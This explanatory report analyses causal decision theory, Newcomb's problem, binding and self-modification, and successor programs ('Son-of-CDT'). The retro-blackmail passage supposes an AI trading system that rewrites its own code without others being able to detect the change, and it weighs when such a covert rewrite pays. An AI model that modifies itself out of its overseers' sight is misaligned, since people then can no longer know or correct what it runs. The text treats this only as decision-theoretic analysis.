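# Causal decision theory, precommitment and self-modification: does an agent refuse to bind itself because of its decision theory or its values?

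## Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory and the agent in question

According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, counting only what the act causes. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes. People who follow CDT in this puzzle nearly always leave with a thousand dollars, while people who make the other choice nearly always leave with a million. Causal decision theorists accept this, and they also accept that anyone who learns of the puzzle early enough should bind themselves to the other choice.

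Suppose an agent chooses as CDT recommends whenever it stands in front of the boxes, but turns down every offer to settle that choice in advance because it values the gain that the choice itself will offer. This agent may not be a causal decision theorist, and it is unclear whether its refusal comes from how it makes decisions or from what it cares about.

### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) credits a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick with introducing it to philosophers. An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already guessed which it will do. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing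 and left that box empty if she expected two-boxing. She has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The usual argument for two-boxing does not depend on probabilities. The million is either in the opaque box or not, and nothing the agent does now will change that. If it is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 and taking only the opaque box yields nothing. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more in either case, so it is said to dominate one-boxing.

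Dominance reasoning can go wrong when the act influences which state obtains. In an example from Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?*, an extortionist tells a moviegoer that she can pay $10 or come back to a smashed windshield. Whether the windshield is going to be intact or broken, she does better to keep the $10. But she should obviously pay, because paying keeps the windshield intact. Two-boxers therefore rely on causal dominance, which compares acts only across states that the agent knows it cannot influence. This principle applies to the contents of the opaque box but not to the state of the windshield, which depends on whether the moviegoer pays.

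In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31.2% favoured taking one.

### Causal and evidential expected utility

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes the expected utility of an act in a form that fits CDT and its main rival equally well:

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w)

The sum runs over every possibility w. The agent's utility u(w) is a number for how much it values w's being the case, and cr(w : a) stands for some measure of how likely w is given the act a. The two theories use different measures.

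Evidential decision theory (EDT) puts in cr(w | a), the agent's credence (its degree of belief) in w conditional on its doing a. The recommended act is then the one whose performance would be the best news about outcomes. CDT puts in the agent's credence that w would come about if it were to do a. Where the uncertain facts K lie wholly outside the agent's influence, the causal formula reduces to a simpler one, in which the probabilities do not depend on the act:

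EU(a) = Σ P(K) × u(K and a)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes several other formulations, including those of Robert Stalnaker, Brian Skyrms and David Lewis. They recommend the same choice in Newcomb's problem, so the simple version is enough here.

Let one dollar be worth one unit of utility, and let q be the agent's probability that the million is in the opaque box. On CDT:

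Two-boxing: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = 1,000,000q + 1,000

One-boxing: q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 0 = 1,000,000q

The difference is exactly $1,000 whatever q is, as Spencer and Wells also prove. It is the *local causal gain* of two-boxing. The local causal gain of a chosen act is how much better its expected effects are than those of the best alternative available at the same choice.

On EDT there is no single q, because the agent's choice is itself evidence about the prediction. Taking the predictor to be 99% reliable whichever act the agent performs, the sums are:

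One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

EDT therefore favours one-boxing by a wide margin, and would still favour it for any predictor that is right more than about 50.05% of the time.

An agent that follows CDT and knows that it will two-box puts q at about 0.01, so it expects to leave with $11,000, the same figure that EDT assigns to two-boxing. The theories disagree only about the value of one-boxing. The causal formula says this agent would get $10,000 on average if it took one box instead, since the opaque box is almost certainly empty, while the evidential formula gives $990,000.

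Two-boxing resembles advice that most people find sensible in a medical setting, though it can look perverse in Newcomb's problem. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless and a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. Smoking is evidence that the agent has the lesion but doesn't cause it, so a CDT agent smokes. An agent that follows EDT in its simplest form abstains to avoid that evidence, and so gives up the pleasure without improving its health.

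Some philosophers who two-box in Newcomb's problem object to CDT because of other cases. Spencer and Wells imagine an agent who must choose one of three things: an envelope containing $40, or either of two opaque boxes containing $100 between them. A reliable predictor who likes to frustrate people has put the whole $100 in whichever box she expected the agent to leave, or $50 in each if she expected the agent to take the envelope. The boxes' causal expected values must add up to $100, so at least one is $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. Spencer and Wells think that a rational agent takes it, because whichever box the agent chose would very probably be empty. They build on cases like this one to argue that even causal dominance is a false principle. They still defend two-boxing, but on the ground that rational choice aims at the act that would in fact turn out best. The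 agent knows which act that is in Newcomb's problem, but not in the envelope case. If they are right, CDT fails as a general theory but is still correct to recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. An FDT agent takes one box because it reasons that if it chose differently, an accurate predictor would have predicted differently.

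### What an agent wants and how it chooses

Meacham's formula separates an agent's values from its decision rule, two things that ordinary talk about motives conflates. The utilities describe what the agent values. The decision rule turns beliefs, values and options into a choice by maximising expected utility of one kind or the other. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction when they describe a decision function as taking in beliefs and goals and selecting an action. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, likewise start from an agent's beliefs and objectives and then consider which procedure it should apply to them.

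On this picture, the rule places very few demands on an agent's values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the result as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. An agent can follow CDT in pursuit of money, revenge or stamps. The philosopher Johanna Thoma distinguishes two readings of the theory. On one, a utility function expresses ends that the agent has independently of the theory. Constructivists often hold the other, on which the theory is an account of what it takes to have coherent ends at all. Neither reading dictates what the ends should be, but the second makes the line between rule and value harder to find, because an observer then has only the agent's pattern of preferences as evidence.

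An agent's choice depends on both its decision theory and its values, so the choice alone seldom reveals either. Suppose somebody stole the $1,000 in the clear box from the agent's friend, and the agent would rather lose $5,000 than take it. If this agent follows CDT, it values one-boxing $4,000 more than two-boxing, so it one-boxes. An observer might think it follows EDT. In a comment below his essay *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz says that real people care about integrity, reputation and doing the right thing as well as money, and he wonders how much of the case for FDT depends on leaving these out. The *money-valuing CDT agent*, which follows CDT and values only money, is therefore a useful baseline. If another agent chooses differently, the difference must come from its decision rule, values, beliefs or circumstances.

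An agent's values divide into terminal values, which are things it wants for their own sake, and instrumental values, which are things it wants for what they lead to. Most people who floss value flossing instrumentally. They want healthy gums, and would stop without regret if a mouthwash worked as well. Someone who would keep flossing even if it did nothing for their gums values it terminally.

The money-valuing CDT agent doesn't value local causal gain for its own sake, much as most people don't value flossing for its own sake. It takes the $1,000 gain at the boxes because the gain consists of money. If it saw that giving up a gain of that kind would leave it with more money, no attachment to the gain would stop it.

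### Binding and self-modification

A precommitment is any step an agent takes now to settle a later choice. *Binding*, in the strict sense, is a precommitment that removes the later choice altogether. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens, so he had nothing left to decide once the song began. Schwarz similarly describes someone who binds himself to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem as turning his future self into an automaton that executes the plan without making a decision. So Schwarz can hold that a rational agent might end up one-boxing even though no agent can rationally decide to one-box.

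In *self-modification*, the agent changes its own decision rule or values. It still makes the later choice between the boxes, but makes it differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account of CDT gives the example of a person who prepares for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, and whose eventual one-boxing is "still freely chosen". A causal decision theorist can consider it rational to cultivate the disposition but irrational to one-box later. The disposition could come from adopting EDT, or from keeping CDT and acquiring a strong distaste for clear boxes.

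Meacham distinguishes two senses of "binding". In the first, the agent has extra acts available, each of which leads directly to the outcome of some plan. In the second, the agent has no extra acts but has extra willpower, so it always carries out its plans. He argues that only the extra acts can help an agent that follows standard decision theory. Willpower adds nothing if the agent's plan already accords with the theory, and an agent that carries out a plan that violates the theory no longer follows the theory. Binding in the strict sense corresponds to the extra acts. Willpower corresponds to *resolute choice*, which means carrying out an earlier plan even when a fresh evaluation would favour departing from it.

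The distinction matters to an agent that cares about local causal gains. Suppose that on the evening before the prediction, someone offers the agent a lock for the clear box. With the lock on, the agent can only take the opaque box the next day, so there is no causal gain available. Suppose instead that someone offers a pill that turns the agent into a follower of EDT. The $1,000 is still available the next day, but the agent's later self leaves it. An agent might mind one of these more than the other, depending on exactly what it cares about.

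### The agent that refuses

Suppose the lock is free and never fails, and the predictor will see it before she makes her prediction. The money-valuing CDT agent accepts the lock because it will cause her to fill the opaque box. A second agent agrees about the odds and expects to leave with little more than the $1,000 if it declines. It declines anyway, because tomorrow, at the boxes, it will be able to get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking only the opaque one, and the lock would remove that opportunity.

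This agent resembles one discussed in *Two-boxing is irrational*, which argues against two-boxing in general. The paper argues that a two-boxer who cares about money cannot claim to be doing what will get him the most money, because he is confident that one-boxers get more. He can only aim to get more than he *would* if he took one box. According to the paper, an aim that has to be stated with "would" can justify an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it generates a plain aim, stated without "would", that the act fulfils. A negotiator obsessed with outdoing his rival meets this condition. He believes that the rival would make $1 million in his place, so his plain aim is to make more than $1 million, which rules out an easy deal worth $900,000. The committed two-boxer believes that the opaque box is empty, so his plain aim is to get more than nothing, and he cannot deny that one-boxing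 would achieve that too.

A defender of two-boxing can reject the test and say, as the paper anticipates, that he cares only about the comparative aim. A causal decision theorist can instead reply that money is her only aim, and that "more than I would get otherwise" merely describes how she ranks acts in pursuit of it. The phrase can therefore state a value or describe a decision rule, and the agent that declines the lock could use it in either sense. The paper is also about justification, and an aim that fails to justify a refusal may still be the reason for it. A note in the paper mentions someone who wants to take both boxes "as an end in itself", but sets him aside because the problem is of interest only if monetary gain is the agent's sole aim. The agent that declines the lock may be such a person, with a slightly different end.

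The agent two-boxes, as CDT recommends, but then declines a lock that CDT would have the money-valuing agent accept. This raises the questions of whether it is a causal decision theorist and why it refuses the lock.

The agent's beliefs might partly explain its refusal. If it thinks that the lock will jam, or that the predictor ignores locks, it expects only to lose $1,000 by accepting the offer. The money-valuing CDT agent would refuse if it had the same beliefs. Timing could also explain the refusal. If the offer comes an hour after the predictor has left, the lock can no longer cause the million to be there, so CDT recommends declining. Neither kind of refusal requires an unusual decision rule or unusual values, which is why the example stipulates that the lock is reliable and the prediction is still to come.

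The remaining possible explanations for the refusal are the agent's decision rule and its values. The rule might rank acts without ever counting the million the lock would bring in the lock's favour, in which case the agent would refuse however much it wanted money. Or the agent might follow CDT exactly and place a terminal value on taking local causal gains, which would make it a *local-gain agent*. The lock would then cause it to lose something it values, and it would refuse if it valued that more than the money.

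## When a causal decision theorist binds or rewrites itself

On the evening before the prediction, the agent can accept or decline the lock on the clear box. Neither act is one-boxing or two-boxing, so the dominance argument for two-boxing does not settle which is better. CDT ranks them, like any acts, by what they would cause. Accepting the lock would change what the predictor finds when she examines the agent, and therefore the odds that she fills the opaque box.

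### An offer before the prediction

If the predictor is 99% reliable about locked agents as well as free ones, accepting the lock is worth $990,000, because the agent will take only the opaque box tomorrow and the predictor will very probably have filled it. If the agent declines, it knows it will take both boxes, and it can expect only $11,000. The predictor can see the lock, so she would probably be more than 99% reliable about locked agents, which would make the lock worth slightly more.

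The agent knows it will two-box tomorrow and can prevent that tonight, much as someone who knows he will oversleep sets an alarm. The difference between the two figures is $979,000, and the money-valuing CDT agent would pay anything up to that amount for the lock. It would have to pay whether or not it received the million, so an agent that cared less about each extra dollar as it grew richer would have a lower maximum price. Either agent would clearly take the lock if it were free.

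EDT assigns the same two figures to one-boxing and two-boxing when the agent is at the boxes. The figures match because locking the evening before affects the prediction, whereas one-boxing the next day would only be evidence of it. If the predictor is right with probability r, an early lock is worth (2r − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000 dollars. This is positive when r is above 50.05%, the same threshold above which EDT favours one-boxing.

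MacDermott and colleagues give a similar calculation for a variant in which both boxes are transparent. The agent can commit in advance to one-boxing if the second box is full. If the predictor errs and leaves that box empty, the agent can still take the $1,000, which adds $10 to its average winnings. The commitment raises the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. An EDT agent would accept this offer too, because once it can see the million, taking one box is no longer evidence of a better outcome.

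### An offer after the prediction

Now suppose the offer comes an hour after the predictor has left. Accepting a lock can't change what is in the opaque box, so the agent makes the same comparison as when it chooses whether to take one box or both. The lock costs it $1,000 and brings it nothing. The CDT agent that values money refuses the lock even if it is free, and would pay up to $1,000 to get rid of one it already had.

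Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* puts both attitudes into one story. Before the prediction, a CDT agent pays an assistant $100 to stand by and threaten to shoot the agent unless it leaves the clear box behind. Later, the agent unexpectedly gets a chance to send the assistant away for another $100, and it pays again, even if it believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. If the box is empty, the agent goes home with $800.

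The story depends on the second offer being a surprise. An agent that expected the offer would know that its later self would pay $100 to gain $1,000, so it would see no point in hiring the assistant. It would look instead for a device that cost more than $1,000 to undo.

Such a device could be a contract rather than a lock. If the agent had to forfeit $1,001 for taking both boxes, two-boxing would leave it $1 worse off than one-boxing whatever the opaque box held, so CDT itself would recommend one-boxing. Strictly speaking, this is precommitment without binding, because the agent still makes the choice.

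Yudkowsky calls the agent's reversal a dynamic inconsistency. Whether it counts against CDT is a separate question. The agent's values don't change: it wants only money, both in the evening and in the morning, and it applies the same rule both times. But by morning its acts can no longer affect some things they could have affected in the evening.

The causal decision theorist James Joyce makes a related point in a dialogue that Yudkowsky quotes. Rachel takes the thousand dollars, while Irene, who refused it, is a millionaire. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel says she does, but only because she would like to have had Irene's options, and she doesn't endorse Irene's choice. If Rachel had heard about the arrangement before the psychologist judged her type, she could have acted on her wish, which would have been rational under CDT.

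### How sure the agent must be that it is too late

An agent may not know whether the predictor has already made its prediction. Let p be the agent's probability that the prediction is still to come. Accepting a free lock gains $979,000 with probability p and loses $1,000 with probability 1 − p, so accepting is better whenever p is above 1/980, or about 0.1%. An agent that follows CDT and values only money therefore turns down a free lock only if it is nearly certain that the prediction has already been made.

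In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) requires that participants have ample time to deliberate after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier deliberation might causally influence the prediction. An agent that hears of the puzzle the night before the boxes are filled therefore has a causal reason to resolve then to one-box. For a money-valuing CDT agent, the resolution probably won't help without a commitment device, because both the agent and a good predictor know that the agent will reconsider in the morning.

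An agent might never be too late to influence a predictor that simulates it. Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulated person could not tell that they weren't the real one. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) sets out what CDT recommends to an agent that might be the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 more than two-boxing. If it is the real agent, one-boxing is worth $1,000 less. Provided that a simulated agent cares how much the real one gets, CDT recommends one-boxing whenever the agent's credence that it is the simulation is above 1/1,001. An agent that reasons this way doesn't need a lock, because it will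 leave the clear box anyway.

Neal thinks simulation of this kind is beyond present technology and may always be. The predictors he considers feasible would rely on statistical patterns in what people choose. He argues that a participant facing such a predictor should take both boxes. A causal decision theorist would therefore still refuse to commit to one box after the prediction has been made.

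An early offer can also be worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent two binding precommitments. One would bind it to take one box, starting before the prediction is made. The other would bind it to give up smoking, starting before the cancer spreads, in a world where a lesion causes both cancer and the love of smoking. Citing Burgess (2004), they say that the agent would eagerly accept the first offer and reject the second. Binding itself to one-boxing raises its chance of getting a million dollars, but binding itself not to smoke takes away $1,000 worth of pleasure and does nothing to the lesion. An offer has to come before the event that the agent hopes to influence, and accepting it must be able to causally affect that event.

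A free and reliable lock meets both conditions if it is offered before the predictor has examined the agent or made its prediction. Refusing it does not follow from CDT and a desire for money, because by the agent's own causal calculation, refusing costs it $979,000.

### Choosing a new decision rule

A lock deals with only one choice, so an agent that expects to meet many predictors, in situations it can't list in advance, would do better to change how it chooses. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that, by CDT's own standard, an agent should stop using CDT if it is about to face a situation in which CDT does badly.

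The agent evaluates rewriting itself in the same way. It considers what would happen if it installed each available program and ranks the results by its present values. The program doesn't have to follow the agent's own view of two-boxing. To the agent that values money, installing a rule that one-boxes is worth as much as the lock, and so is installing a distaste for clear boxes strong enough to outweigh $1,000.

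Suppose, following Yudkowsky, that a CDT agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and that a predictor will make her prediction at 9 a.m. She might base it on a scan of the agent's brain from 8 a.m., or on one from 6 a.m. At 7 a.m. the agent compares three programs as follows, where q is its probability that the million will be in the box, given the earlier scan:

| Program installed at 7 a.m. | Prediction uses the 8 a.m. scan | Prediction uses the 6 a.m. scan |
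|---|---|---|
| Always two-box | $11,000 | 1,000,000q + 1,000 |
| Always one-box | $990,000 | 1,000,000q |
| One-box only if the scan came after 7 a.m. | $990,000 | 1,000,000q + 1,000 |

q is the same for all three programs, because the agent can't do anything at 7 a.m. to alter a scan taken at 6 a.m. The program that distinguishes between the scans is therefore at least as good as the others in both columns. It is also odd, because the agent will tend to leave with about $11,000 when the predictor uses the earlier scan and $990,000 when she uses the later one, even though she may be equally accurate in both cases. With the earlier scan, she can work out how the agent will rewrite itself.

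*Son-of-CDT* is whatever procedure a CDT agent would replace itself with if it could. Yudkowsky describes it as following logical decision theory, the family of theories that includes FDT, about correlations that form after 7 a.m., and CDT about correlations that formed before. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, a short encyclopedia entry, describes a successor that acts as if it controls things logically correlated with its choices, but only if they are also causally downstream of its creation. The successor one-boxes if the predictor examined the successor itself, but two-boxes if she examined the original CDT agent and worked out what successor it would produce.

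According to Arbital, any agents the successor creates will keep the same cut-off, which fits how the successor reasons. At noon, it already acts as if its choices determine predictions based on scans from 8 a.m., so it doesn't want to give that up by moving the cut-off to noon. It also sees nothing to gain from one-boxing against a scan from 6 a.m., so it has no reason to move the cut-off earlier.

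### Correlations an agent is born into

An agent may never get an early enough chance to do what the table recommends. The standard example is the twin prisoner's dilemma. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Both know they reason the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

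These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's place. Yudkowsky and Soares credit David Lewis with showing that the two problems have the same structure. Defecting is worth $1,000 more than cooperating whatever the twin does, so a CDT agent defects. Her twin does the same, and each leaves with $1,000.

Soares and Fallenstein use smaller payoffs to show how much the timing of an agent's self-rewriting matters. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A CDT agent may rewrite itself at time 1. Someone copies it at time 2. Both copies may rewrite themselves at time 3, and they play against each other at time 4.

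At time 1 the agent reasons that whatever it installs will also be in the copy. If it installs cooperation, both will cooperate and it will get 2. If it leaves CDT in place, both will defect and it will get 1. So it rewrites itself. (This assumes that the players can't tell which of them is the original. If they could, the agent would do better still with a program that made the original defect and the copy cooperate, for a payoff of 3.)

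Suppose instead that the agent lets time 1 go by. At time 3 the copy exists and is causally separate. If the copy cooperates with probability p, the agent expects 2p from making itself cooperate and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it declines to rewrite itself. The copy reasons the same way and also declines.

Soares and Fallenstein stress that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout. At time 1, CDT recommends cooperating, but at time 3 it recommends defecting, because the agent can then affect fewer things. The refusal to self-modify in their example therefore comes wholly from the decision rule. An agent created with its twin already in the next room would be at time 3 from the start, and would never see a reason to modify itself.

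Yudkowsky makes the same distinction for Son-of-CDT. An agent that rewrote itself at 7 a.m. would cooperate with a clone made after that time and defect against one made earlier. The older clone would have rewritten itself in the same way as soon as it could, so the two would be running identical programs, but they would still defect against each other.

### Retro-blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein's most elaborate case involves an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market, and it begins with ordinary blackmail. An honest researcher who can perfectly predict such systems gets hold of its source code. She has written a virus that, once released, will cost both her and the system at least $150 million unless the system wires her $100 million within a day. She is very averse to risk, so she will release the virus only if she is confident that the system will pay.

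Once the virus is out, a CDT system pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this, so she releases the virus. But if the system could precommit to refusing before she obtained its code, she would read the precommitment and not release the virus. CDT recommends paying for such a precommitment, up to $100 million if blackmail is otherwise certain. So far, this case has the same structure as the early lock, with larger sums.

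The retro-blackmail problem changes the order of events:

1. The researcher obtains the system's original source code.
2. The system learns of the situation and has an opportunity to rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay.
3. The researcher, who knows about that opportunity, predicts from the original code what the system will do, and decides whether to release the virus.
4. If she releases it, the system either pays $100 million or suffers the damage.

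At step 2, the system regards the researcher's prediction as beyond its influence. She will be reasoning about an instance of the original code, and nothing the system now does to itself will change how that instance behaves. Let d be the probability that she releases the virus. In millions of dollars, the system compares:

Install the refusal: −150d

Leave things as they are: −100d

The rewrite costs $50 million for every unit of d, so the system declines it. The researcher foresees that too, releases the virus and collects her $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a system certain its simulated counterpart would decline the rewrite might pay $49 million to stop anyone from installing it, bringing its losses to $149 million. A system that would have installed the refusal loses nothing, because the researcher never releases the virus.

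Rewriting itself earlier doesn't help a CDT system if the blackmailer will work from the code the system had when it was first switched on. Soares and Fallenstein think the system would decline the rewrite even before the blackmailer had obtained that code, for the same reason. They also consider a variant of CDT that chooses whole policies, such as "never pay", instead of single acts. The variant refuses ordinary blackmail but still pays in the retro case, because it treats the blackmailer's model of the original code as causally independent of its choice.

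The result depends on the researcher never checking whether the system has changed. Suppose the system could show her its new code before step 3, and let c be the chance that she would notice and hold off. If she is otherwise certain to release the virus, installing the refusal costs 150(1 − c) on average, while leaving the code unchanged costs a certain 100. CDT therefore recommends the rewrite when c is above one third. A cautious blackmailer with $150 million of her own at stake would have good reason to look. Retro-blackmail is a coherent thought experiment, but it requires a victim that can change itself and can't let anyone know it has done so.

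### Whether Son-of-CDT is good enough

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that CDT cannot repair itself. Yudkowsky and Arbital similarly describe the successor as a program that keeps CDT's behaviour wherever someone acts on information from before the rewrite. The causal calculation in the table above supports them, because the CDT agent had a positive reason to make its successor two-box against the 6 a.m. scan. Each such case was worth $1,000.

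Some defenders of CDT reply that the complaint is confused, since Son-of-CDT is by definition the best program to run. If a program affects the world only through the acts it outputs, a designer can't do better than CDT. If it also affects the world in other ways, for instance because other people read it, the best program depends on the circumstances. A competent CDT agent will then work out which program is best and install it. On this view, anyone who wants an excellent decision-maker should build a causal decision theorist and let it find its own replacement.

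By definition, Son-of-CDT has the best expected effects from the moment of installation of all the programs that the CDT agent could install. But this is true only from the CDT agent's standpoint at that moment, and the people who build the agent choose earlier.

Suppose the designers of the trading system are writing its original code, which a retro-blackmailer will one day read. If they write a program that refuses blackmail, she will leave it alone. If they write a CDT program and trust it to improve itself, she will see that it won't install the refusal, and it will lose $100 million. Writing the program that refuses from the start causes the better outcome, so even by the standards of CDT, running a CDT agent and accepting whatever it builds is not always the best the designers can do.

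Defenders of CDT can accept this and deny that it matters much. A CDT agent is vulnerable only to parties who act on its state before the rewrite, and it might rewrite itself very soon after it starts. The size of the loss then depends on how many correlations predate the rewrite. Some may think that the universe contains many distant agents who reason alike but cannot affect one another. On that view, every agent starts out in an enormous twin prisoner's dilemma, and a CDT agent could never rewrite itself early enough to avoid the loss. Those who doubt that such agents exist, or who deny that a choice here could control what they do, will see no loss.

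There is a sharper disagreement about bargaining. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of $10 and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Yudkowsky argues that if the players know each other's code, an agent that follows logical decision theory will get $9 against a CDT agent, whether it proposes or responds. The CDT agent takes $1 because $1 is better than nothing. Critics of CDT add that a CDT agent's successors will inherit this weakness, because the opponent can work out in advance that the agent would build a compliant successor and set its demand accordingly.

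Defenders answer that the opponent would need to recognise a CDT agent's successors. A CDT agent can create new agents anywhere and by any means, including by persuading a human to write one. If successors include every agent born after the first causal decision theorist, they include everyone alive. Narrower definitions based on who deliberately created whom also include nearly everyone, since many engineers have followed CDT or had parents who did.

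Whether a CDT agent builds a successor that refuses unfair splits depends on what the opponent responds to. If the opponent examines the successor and lowers its demand when it finds one that refuses, the CDT agent builds a refuser because it gains by doing so. If the opponent fixed its demand by reasoning about the CDT parent, and would stick to $9 whatever successor it met, refusing would only forfeit $1, so the parent builds a successor that accepts. The definition of Son-of-CDT doesn't specify which kind of opponent the successor will meet.

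Some people dispute that the successor would divide correlations by date. A CDT agent that wants to cause as many paperclips as possible could hand control to a successor that treats old and new correlations differently, or to one that follows logical decision theory in every case. The second successor one-boxes against all predictors, and agents that do so end up with more resources, so it seems that the CDT agent should choose that one.

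This objection assumes that the choice of successor can still affect the prediction. It can if the predictor examines the successor, but then the two candidates behave alike and the agent has no reason to prefer either. If the predictor relied on an earlier scan, the all-purpose successor gives up $1,000 without causing the million to appear. The CDT agent therefore prefers the divided successor. It would choose the all-purpose one only if its options were restricted. If the agent at 7 a.m. could install only "always one-box" or "always two-box", it would choose "always one-box" as long as it put the probability of a later scan above 1/980.

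The objection is right that the usual description is too simple, because the date of a prediction doesn't determine how the successor treats it. In Yudkowsky's example, both predictions take place at 9 a.m., two hours after the rewrite, and the successor treats them differently because only one depends causally on the rewrite. A prediction made years later would still count as old if the predictor was too far away for any signal from the rewrite to arrive, while one that started from the 6 a.m. scan would count as new if the predictor checked the scan against the agent's current code.

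The description also leaves out unusual environments. Yudkowsky imagines a being called Upsilon who fills the opaque box only for agents that pick whichever option comes first in alphabetical order. A CDT agent that expected to meet Upsilon and could rewrite itself first would install that rule. Yudkowsky regards such a problem as unfair because the reward depends on how an agent chooses and not just on what it chooses, but CDT counts any reward that a rewrite would cause. Son-of-CDT is therefore a different program in different environments. A CDT agent's willingness to install a rule shows that installing it would be beneficial, but is little evidence of whether the agent thinks the rule is correct.

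### The refusals that CDT explains

The money-valuing CDT agent accepts a free and reliable lock whenever the predictor has yet to examine it and will take the lock into account. It may refuse to bind or rewrite itself in these circumstances:

- It is almost certain that the prediction has already taken place.
- The other party will act later but will rely on information that the change can't reach, as in retro-blackmail or a dilemma with a twin who already exists.
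- The change concerns a mere symptom, as with the promise not to smoke.
- The price is higher than the expected gain, or a cheaper device such as the $1,001 forfeit would do the same job.
- It believes that the device will fail, that the predictor will ignore it, or that she does no better than chance.
- It expects a better offer before the prediction and is confident that the offer will arrive in time.

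## Ways to value local causal gains for their own sake

The agent that declines the free lock has none of these reasons to refuse. If it follows CDT, it must be refusing because of something it wants, and the obvious candidate is the causal gain it will be able to take at the boxes. But most ways of valuing such gains for their own sake give an agent no reason to refuse.

*Two-boxing is irrational* gives the closest earlier description of such an agent, a two-boxer whose sole aim is to get more than he would by taking one box. Nobody offers him a lock, and whether he would accept one depends on how widely he applies his aim. If it concerns only the choice of boxes, he refuses the lock whatever it would bring him, because he can achieve his aim tomorrow only if he is still free to choose. If his aim at every choice is to get more than he would by the alternative, he accepts the lock, because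 accepting it tonight would get him $979,000 more on average than declining it.

The following five agents separate these possibilities and some others:

1. The *summing agent* values the total of its local causal gains.
2. The *bonus agent* values money, plus a bonus for taking the extra $1,000 by its own choice.
3. The *penalty agent* values money, minus a penalty whenever it knowingly passes up a gain.
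4. The *constraint agent* will never arrange to forgo a gain.
5. The *immediate-payoff agent* cares only about what its present act yields at once.

These agents and the arithmetic about them are new to this report. Unless stated otherwise, each agent follows CDT, the predictor is 99% reliable, and the lock is free and offered before the prediction.

### How taking a gain can have utility

Although CDT counts only what an act causes, an agent that follows it can value the act of taking a gain, because the theory assigns utilities to whole outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these outcomes must include every relevant consideration. If an agent is averse to risk, for example, each possible outcome of a risky act must include the risk. An outcome can include the act of taking a gain in the same way.

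The encyclopedia also describes a version of the formula that uses an agent's basic desires directly. Suppose an agent wants only health, worth 4, and wisdom, worth 8. An act that gives it an even chance of each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6. A local-gain agent could similarly have one basic desire for money and another for taking gains.

There is a difficulty about how to measure the gains. Suppose an agent receives a bonus of $600,000 whenever it chooses the better of two acts, and "better" means better by its own complete utilities, bonuses included. If accepting the lock is the better act tonight, the agent earns one bonus by accepting, or one tomorrow if it declines:

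Accept: 990,000 + 600,000 = 1,590,000

Decline: 11,000 + 600,000 = 611,000

Accepting is better, as assumed. But if declining is the better act tonight, the agent earns two bonuses by declining and none by accepting:

Accept: 990,000

Decline: 11,000 + 600,000 + 600,000 = 1,211,000

Declining is now better, which is also what we assumed. Because each assumption supports the choice it assumes, the agent's values don't settle what it should do. Measuring gains only in money avoids this circularity.

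### Adding up the gains

The summing agent counts each gain in dollars and subtracts any gain that it passes up. Tonight's offer is itself a choice, with a gain of $979,000 for accepting. The agent's totals are:

Accept: 979,000 tonight + 0 tomorrow = 979,000

Decline: −979,000 tonight + 1,000 tomorrow = −978,000

The agent accepts, and by its own values it has twice as much reason to accept as the money-valuing agent. If it ignored the gains it passed up instead of subtracting them, declining would score 1,000, and it would still accept.

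The summing agent would refuse only if it left tonight's choice out of the total. Accepting would then score 0 and declining 1,000. But it is hard to see why an agent that values causal gains would leave out the largest one available, since tonight's choice, like tomorrow's, is between two acts with different effects.

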